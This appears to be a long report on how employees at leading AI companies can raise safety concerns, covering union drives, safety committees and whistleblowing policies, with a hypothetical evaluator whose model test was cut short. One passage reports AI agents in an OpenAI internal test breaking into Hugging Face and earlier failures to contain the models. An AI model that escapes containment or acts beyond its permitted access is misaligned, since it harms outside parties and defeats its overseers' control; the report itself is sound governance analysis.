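The executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agreed with it, and Google's leaders may have carefully considered the arguments against military work before rejecting them, so it would be too simple to conclude that companies listen only when doing so requires no sacrifice. Employees are not entitled to get their way, but the people who signed the DeepMind petitions could not tell whether leaders had considered and refused their requests or ignored them, because nobody had to give them a decision with reasons.

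### Writing to the chief executive

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to influence the same agreement by himself. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a 25-page proposal he wrote with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon. He says that experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they did not take it up before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted to Turner that Google would not sign, and he left the company after it did.

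This account comes only from someone who resigned over the matter, and policy staff may have read his proposal more closely than he knew. By his account, he had better access than most employees. He reached the chief executive in his own words, and the chief executive sent the document to people competent to judge it. His concern got through intake and sorting, but nobody was then obliged to decide anything by a particular date.

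Andreas Kirsch has argued that trust is not governance. The Irish Times reports that he was a Google DeepMind employee in September 2026 when he wrote publicly that he was worried AI would kill everyone. His distinction fits Turner's experience well. An employee may have good reason to trust a chief executive, and the chief executive may mean to follow up. Governance would give the employee something to rely on if the executive forgot, changed his mind or left, such as a rule that named policy staff must answer a proposal before the company signs a contract on the subject.

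The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project, aims to give employees more influence together than any of them has alone. When Pamela Mishkin announced it, she encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use the leverage this gave them.

That leverage exists because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Unlike a working group, a coalition that crosses company boundaries can't be dissolved by a single employer. But an employer can decline to meet it, and the coalition can't see a company's test logs unless a member brings them out, which may breach a confidentiality agreement. The coalition could perhaps tell the evaluator how other companies test similar models, but she could not safely show it her own company's test plan.

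### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign for union recognition at Google DeepMind in London comes closest to creating a staff council. If it succeeds, the law will require the company to deal with representatives whom management did not pick.

The union campaign at Google DeepMind grew mainly out of objections to military use of Google's AI, particularly by Israel and the United States, rather than fears that a model might escape control. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only existing members took part, though some headlines said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The organisers wrote to management asking it to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 staff.

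According to Computer Weekly, the employees wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI and to restore an abandoned commitment not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and the right for individuals to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds. If negotiations failed, some were prepared to consider a "research strike", in which they would stop work that improves core products such as the Gemini assistant.

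On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the organisers. On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a binding ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that management "refused to come to the table". He said management had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. A company spokesperson said that Google DeepMind had consistently listened to employees on both sides of the question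 and had acted in good faith from the outset.

By 1 December staff were expecting a vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number whom the unions would represent at 1,200, and says that the organisers hope more than half of them will take part. (A different union, Prospect, has meanwhile obtained an agreement that lets it speak to Google's staff in the UK, as Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports. The right to speak to staff is much less than the right to bargain for them.)

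A recognised union would be independent in ways that a working group is not. Its members would choose its officers and agenda, and the company could not close it in a reorganisation. Managers can now decide whether to take a petition seriously, but they would have to negotiate with a union.

But they might have to negotiate about little. British law confines a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). The company similarly described the request it had declined as one to bargain collectively over pay, hours and holiday. An ethics oversight body for Google's contracts seems well outside those matters. An individual right to refuse work is a more promising demand, because what an employee must do in her job is at least arguably a working condition. Google could also agree to bargain over more than the law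 requires, perhaps to avoid a research strike.

Suppose the organisers won all their demands, and the evaluator worked in London. The right to refuse would let her decline to sign off a test she thought too short, but her manager could then ask a colleague to sign instead, and the launch would go ahead. The union might take up how long such tests should last in general, but it would have little to offer on this one, because union officers need no training in judging whether a model can break into a network. She also has only a week, and unions work slowly by that standard. The DeepMind organisers asked for recognition in May and were still waiting for a ballot in December.

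### Greg Brockman's second donation

Without a union, council or working group, staff at OpenAI have obtained at least part of what they wanted from a senior executive. The dispute concerned politics and money, not the safety of a particular model, but many of those involved saw it as a question of whether their company would accept regulation.

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, and in February it told The New York Times that it expected the money in the first quarter. Brockman described the gift as personal, but some employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders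 to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

In the spring the complaints reached the global affairs team, which handles OpenAI's relations with governments. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to explain how the company was connected to the super PAC. This account comes from one employee, who spoke to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

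OpenAI responded on 1 June with a public post stating that no outside political group spoke for it or represented its views. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees the post in advance. Several were pleased, and one technical researcher, Shantanu Jain, said that staff could now show it to people working in Congress.

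About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction for people there. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time". This became public only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down, and a fair amount of evidence supports that. Brockman told employees first, in a message that was close to an apology, and gave the effect on them as his reason. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

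The timing complicates the story, because the second payment was due by the end of March and was already overdue before the May meeting with Lehane and well before the Slack message. Brockman may also have had his own doubts. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. OpenAI also dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Another group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had given Leading the Future $50 million, opposed SB 315. A second donation would have tied Brockman, OpenAI's president, more closely to a super PAC whose other main backers disagreed with his company's new position.

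Staff pressure may still have been important. Employees may have started complaining before the reported meeting, and they had asked for the shift on the Illinois bills. The two explanations are also compatible. If Brockman stopped giving because the donations distracted his colleagues, those colleagues had created the distraction. They only had to make supporting the super PAC more trouble than it was worth to him, which they could do without convincing him that it was doing harm. He may also have found it less worthwhile already. Staff pressure most likely hastened or settled a decision he was drifting towards, but the public evidence can't rule out that he would have stopped anyway.

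The answer the staff obtained was also incomplete. Transformer found that OpenAI's post did not mention that Lehane was one of several people who had advised on the creation of the super PAC Leading the Future. People in AI policy believed that he had also picked one of its two leaders, which neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied when asked. The head of an affiliated group, Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him. Leading the Future's spokesperson said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Whoever is right about the funding, employees had taken their questions to a department whose head had advised on the super PAC's creation. They had no independent investigator to go to, and some were reassured by an answer that omitted facts they would probably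 have wanted.

The money mattered less to Leading the Future than to OpenAI's staff. The group still had its $50 million from the Andreessen Horowitz side and kept spending in the congressional elections. Employees had changed only what their own president did.

They had several advantages that someone with a narrower concern would lack. The donation was in the news, so they could discuss it without disclosing anything confidential, and hundreds of people could form an opinion on it without technical training. The argument could run for months, and Brockman could end it without reducing the company's revenue. The evaluator lacks nearly all of these advantages. Only a few colleagues know that the test stopped after four days, and most of the others would need the logs to form a view. A delay would cost the company money, and if she tried to build support on Slack, she might spend the whole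 week explaining the test.

Informal pressure also leaves people with nothing they can enforce later. Brockman's message contained no promise, and "at this time" left him free to give again after the elections or once staff had moved on. Some employees seem not to have considered the matter closed. In July, the month after his message, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 of their own money for the Guardrails Alliance.

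## Safety committees of executives and directors

At the largest AI companies, only a few executives can stop a model launch, and a committee of directors sometimes oversees them. The directors have less at stake in a particular launch date, but they work part-time and get most of their information from the executives.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors (Bret Taylor, the chair, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of safety systems. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company, so the title of IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* was fair. Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joined the committee in June. The committee could only make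 recommendations to the full board. An employee who told it that Altman was rushing a launch would have been appealing to a group that included Altman and five people who worked under him, with outsiders in the minority.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described an "independent Board oversight committee" under a new chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* pointed out that Altman was no longer a member. The new list of members included no employees.

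The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model that OpenAI released that month. In an update for an AI summit in Paris the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the power to delay launches, without mentioning the full board.

But company leaders brief the committee on those tests. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, the leader who cut her test short might also be the one presenting it to the directors.

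### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected, so OpenAI made commitments to avoid an objection.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not be a director of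 the for-profit company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

The power to go beyond the company's thresholds would help the evaluator most, because she would only have to persuade the committee that the missing six days mattered, without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

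Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025). The agreements made those powers harder to remove quietly. They did less to make the committee's members independent, because the other three also sat on the for-profit board. Those three had to set aside shareholders' interests when they turned from revenue to safety.

Both states tried to reduce this overlap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who serve only on the nonprofit board. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only one, according to a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by AI policy groups that had criticised the restructuring. OpenAI had appointed two new directors in July, but they served on both boards and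 ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have closed the gap. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and attend the for-profit board as a non-voting observer. That meets Delaware's condition. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", so a strict reader might question whether a new director counts, though the objection seems minor.

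From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That would count against him under some tests of independence, but he left five years ago and has since founded a separate research organisation. He also advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI. For the evaluator, his expertise may matter more than his distance from management. Kolter had been the only machine learning researcher among the committee's four members. Christiano is a second member who could read her test logs and judge whether four days were enough.

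### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered six months later, at the trial of a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that it had asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

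This is unusually good evidence that a safety committee can stop a launch, at least temporarily. It doesn't specify which models were involved, how long they were delayed, or whether an employee's concern played any part. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The informal delays may be more promising for someone in the evaluator's position, because she doesn't need the committee to declare the model dangerous. If one director asked to see the daily test logs before the final review, he would see that only four days of testing had been done, and the easiest way to satisfy him might be to run the other six.

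Someone has to think of asking, though, and the committee seems to have little help. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company that the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to that oversight. The campaign is looking for faults, and there may be staff whom OpenAI has not announced. Still, the need for such staff was obvious from the start. Nathan Calvin, one of its authors, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

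OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree, the nonprofit board's decision prevails. If the committee is short of staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit board has not insisted on more. Its members may not see the need. Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

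The committee oversees OpenAI's review of the break-in at Hugging Face, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity by AI agents to the test that was running, and had advised that stopping it "was not required".

The committee may not have had to approve a decision like that. Its best-defined power is over releases, and OpenAI was still testing these models internally. The agreement also mentions model development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. The evaluator's concern about a launch therefore falls more clearly within the committee's authority than a colleague's concern that an internal experiment should stop.

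### The Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, a doubt about a test would normally reach the Safety Advisory Group well before it reached a director. The group is made up of senior staff from several parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, it assesses which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and whether the safeguards are good enough. In February 2025, for example, it classified deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, as medium risk.

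OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but under the company's April 2025 framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, which puts its Safety and Security Committee above Altman, at least on safety.

The group is probably the more useful of the two for checking whether the evaluator is right, because it works from the testing teams' results and its members should be able to tell a four-day test from a ten-day one. But its members are all employees, and Altman can overrule them.

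OpenAI might also be able to bypass the group without breaking any rule that a regulator can enforce. In May 2026 the company published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework omits the group's responsibility for these assessments, and OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law for breaching it but not for breaching the earlier Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy, so the group keeps its role, but with weaker backing than an employee might assume.

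### Reaching an OpenAI director

OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee would have regular contact with "representatives" of the safety and security teams. The announcement did not specify who would pick them, which affects whether staff can use this contact to bypass management. If the heads of those teams attend, an evaluator still needs her own superiors to pass on her concern, but she doesn't if staff elect the representatives or the committee can invite anyone it chooses.

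Kolter's right to information covers only what the for-profit board receives, so it doesn't solve the problem either. If a vice-president keeps the evaluator's email from that board, nothing in the agreement would bring it to Kolter's attention.

Someone with a safety concern could write to Kolter directly. A private message might be more effective than the three dismissed researchers' open letter, but the published terms do not entitle the sender to an answer.

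The nonprofit could easily change that by employing a secretary for the committee, who would read messages from staff, log them, and pass them to the directors unedited. The company would have to pay for the post if the nonprofit board decided it was reasonably necessary.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has a named person for one type of concern, breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This policy sets out the tests and safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, described who receives reports of a breach. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so an employee would need to check the current text before relying on these details.

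Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report a possible breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if they wished. The officer had to deal with these reports, promptly tell the board about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe, and keep the board informed of other substantial cases. If a report concerned the officer's own conduct, one or more directors would receive it instead.

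That exception was necessary because the officer also approved decisions to train and release models. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the job. He was well placed to understand a report and act on it the same day.

Suppose the evaluator worked at Anthropic, and Kaplan had approved her model based on documents describing a ten-day test that had lasted only four days. If somebody had misled him, he would be the ideal person to tell, but if he had known the real length, her report should go to a director. She might not know which is true, so the safest rule would let her report to a director in either case, without first accusing Kaplan of anything.

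Her report would also have to be about a breach. If the policy required a test but did not say how long it should last, a four-day test might comply. She would then have an ordinary disagreement about risk, which the officer could listen to without having to investigate.

Anthropic has disclosed small breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it said that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some others might have missed basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the risk was minimal. The disclosure came from its own review of its first year under the policy, and there is no sign that an employee's report prompted it.

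Anthropic's board receives the most serious reports, but its members include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. When a rule sends a complaint to "one or more" directors, the channel's independence depends on which directors receive it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. Anthropic created it so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its directors. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to consult the trust about policy changes and inform it of major decisions about a model's safeguards, but did not name the trust as a recipient of staff reports. A worried trustee could question the directors, and the trust could eventually replace those it elects, but the policy gave it no power to delay an imminent launch.

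Under its newer policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and has said it will seek external review of them under certain conditions, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI. An outside reviewer might notice a shortened test if the report gave the test's length.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has had more councils than the other companies, and it is harder to tell which of them can stop anything. As of March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described two, both led by executives. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles and advised the teams doing the work. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The AGI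 Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from powerful future systems.

Neither of them appears to approve launches. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum does this, but does not name the forum's members. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

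The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's main safety rules, is a single short paragraph that would tell an employee little more. It states that responsibilities are clearly defined at every level and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures". The GovAI commentary is positive about much of the framework but criticizes this section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

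Those omissions would directly affect someone like the evaluator. The framework allows the company to skip a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That may be sensible, but an employee who disagreed with the decision would first have to find out which body made it, and then whether that body would hear her concerns.

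In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind while remaining Google's chief AI architect, and Demis Hassabis began advising him and working on wider questions about AGI, as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* explains. Staff who had relied on personal access to Hassabis, as Alex Turner did with his proposal for the Pentagon, could still write to him, but he no longer ran DeepMind.

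DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Staff worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that they also feared losing access.

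The move has some merit because the team no longer answers to the people who build and launch DeepMind's models. However, part of global affairs' work is to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, which is harder if the team finds otherwise.

Access may be the bigger loss, because a reviewer in another department may learn that a test ended early only if somebody remembers to send the results. Google said in the April framework that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", but that was before the transfer, so it doesn't show whether the team still sees models early enough to object. A rule giving the team access to every model before launch, whichever department the team belonged to, would address much of the staff's concern.

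The transfer may also have affected the Responsibility and Safety Council. King's title suggests that her work was close to that of the team that moved. If she moved with the team and kept her seat, one of the council's two chairs now reports to global affairs.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a safety committee, the Deployment Safety Board. They set it up in 2021, with representatives of both companies, to approve the release of OpenAI's more capable models. Each company could in principle check the other, but both stood to profit from a release.

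The best-known dispute about the board concerns Microsoft's test in India in late 2022 of a version of its Bing search engine that the board had not reviewed. This version used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. When The New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed it.

The episode came up again at the Musk trial in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach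 to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

Campbell's point is a good one even though nothing terrible happened in India. When small releases bypass a committee, both its members and the people bypassing it get used to it. The case also suggests that a right of approval needs a practical means of enforcement, since Microsoft could switch the model on without the board. If the engineers who control access to a model could not release it without signed approval, skipping the committee would take a deliberate act by several people.

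OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test by chance. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and asked whether he knew about it, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

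An ordinary employee did get past management there, and a director with the right to see documents could check what the chief executive had told her. But the employee relied on a chance meeting in a hallway, and the test had already begun. The evaluator has a week and may not recognize any of the directors.

### The committees compared

The table describes each body based on its company's most recent account or the reporting above. Anthropic's entries follow the May 2025 policy.

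| Body | Members | Executive share | Powers | Access for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 | Four directors and five senior employees | Six of nine, including the chief executive | Advises the full board | Through members who were also managers |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee, September 2026 | Kolter, Christiano and, if none has left, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | None | Can require safeguards and halt a release | Contact with "representatives" of safety teams; no published right to a hearing |
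| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff from several teams | All employees; number of executives unclear | Assesses risks and safeguards; the chief executive or his delegate decides | Through the results that testing teams submit |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One person; Jared Kaplan from October 2024 | The officer is an executive | Approves training and release decisions; handles reports of policy breaches | Direct, and anonymous if the employee wishes |
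| Anthropic: board of directors | Outside directors, the chief executive and the president | At least two | Oversees the company; approves changes to the policy | Direct if the report concerns the officer; otherwise through the officer |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | None | Can elect a majority of directors; advises on changes to the policy | No stated route |
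| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | Chairs: Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, as of March 2026 | Both chairs; other members not named | Reviews projects and advises teams | No stated route |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, as of March 2026 | The leader; other members not named | Works with the other council on extreme risks | No stated route |
| Google DeepMind: Launch Review forum | Not named | Unclear | Approves model releases | "Escalation procedures", without details |
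| Google: AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Unclear | Advises the board and management | No stated route |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Deployment Safety Board | Representatives of both companies | Unclear | Approved releases of more capable models | No stated route |

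## Hotlines and written whistleblowing policies

Most of the committees in the table have no stated way for staff to contact them. A formal whistleblowing procedure should specify at least who receives a report, what the process is and roughly when the employee will hear back. OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of any leading AI developer, but parts of it would still disappoint someone worried about a launch.

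### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. It includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on developing, testing or using AI. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

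A lawful but dangerous decision therefore qualifies. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, she could report the four-day test without naming a rule that anyone had broken. OpenAI forbids retaliation against her as long as she reasonably believes the matter needs more attention. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws, by contrast, protect people who report violations of the law.

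How OpenAI handles a concern depends heavily on how it is labelled. An employee can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department, a security team, the Compliance team or OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the company updates the employee within 30 days, and later shares as much about the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow. In some cases, including those about harassment or retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

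OpenAI prefers that employees first raise AI safety concerns through ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts on the subject and considers whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may then leave the decision alone, or take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance will tell the employee when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it and does not promise to give reasons.

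Compliance's question suits failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the leaders handling the incident lacked information that another team had. The question would help the evaluator if the head of product believed that testing had lasted ten days when it had lasted four. But if he knew it had lasted four and decided to launch anyway, Compliance could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision, and close the matter without asking whether the decision was right.

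She would have a stronger claim on the company's attention if someone had falsely written in the launch documents that the test was complete. That would probably count as misconduct, so she could expect the company to acknowledge her report within two business days and assign an investigator. But the 30-day update could still arrive three weeks after the launch. A breach of the Preparedness Framework might fall into either category, because OpenAI lists noncompliance with it as a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. She may not know at first whether her manager broke a rule on purpose or forgot it.

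An employee's report may never reach the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI now says it "may" notify the committee about misconduct, depending on how serious the allegations are. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the committee. The company may still follow that process internally, but an employee can't tell from the current text which reports the directors will see.

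### Anonymity and trade secrets

The Integrity Line takes oral and written reports around the clock. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would reveal who sent an anonymous report. Compliance can ask the reporter for details through the system without learning their name, which matters because a vague report may otherwise lead to no action. In the 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI also forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The current version doesn't include that ban but still prohibits retaliation.

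OpenAI asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then decides whether to tell OpenAI, which is presumably its customer.

OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets when it announced the revised policy. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI justifies this restriction partly by its technology's importance to US national security. The restriction need not affect an internal report, and employees may report to government agencies without telling the company first. But the restriction does affect the evaluator if she wants to show her test logs to a journalist or to a friend who knows more about hacking.

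She would also need to be careful how she collects evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking company documents outside its IT systems, unless the law protects doing so. If she emailed the logs to her personal account, she could be investigated herself. This is one reason to see a lawyer before gathering anything.

### What the other companies have published

Much of the public information about other companies' rules comes from questionnaires by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute cannot check the answers, so they show what each company was willing to claim.

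Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not published its rules for other misconduct at the time, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns. Staff can report anonymously through a system supplied by NAVEX, a contractor. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. The president is an executive as well as a director.

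Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The evaluator could probably raise her concern in the forum even if no rule set the length of her test, but Anthropic describes only the channel for policy breaches as anonymous. The company told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing rules covered credible safety concerns even when nobody had violated a specific policy. She would have to check the internal rules to find out whether she could raise such a concern anonymously.

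Google gave the institute the same answer about credible safety concerns. Its code of conduct is public and bans retaliation, but its detailed policies are internal. In its answers, Google cited the code as its public whistleblowing policy, but the institute decided that it did not count as one. That seems fair, because employees and outsiders need the detailed rules to know how Google would handle a report.

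Meta's code of conduct refers to an unpublished Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta is also writing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and specific and substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will eventually reach Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer could therefore receive a complaint about a launch he had approved.

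xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the narrowest rules of the five. It told the institute in late 2025 that its policy covered violations of laws and regulations, and did not select any of the options about AI safety. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI explained that it kept the policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason for secrecy, since prospective employees would want to read it too.

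| Company | What is public | Does a lawful but dangerous decision qualify? | Who receives or oversees reports | Anonymity | Deadline for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes, for a review without a formal investigation | Compliance, for safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | For misconduct: two business days, then an update within 30 days |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not clearly under the published policy; yes according to its survey answer | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes, with two-way messages | None stated |
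| Google | Code of conduct | Yes, according to its survey answer | Several channels | Yes, according to its survey answer | No clear deadline |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | If the danger is catastrophic, under rules still in preparation | Governance function, Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk, under the same rules | Yes, under the same rules | None stated |
| xAI | No policy | No, according to its survey answer | Legal or compliance department | Yes, but without stated technical protection | None |

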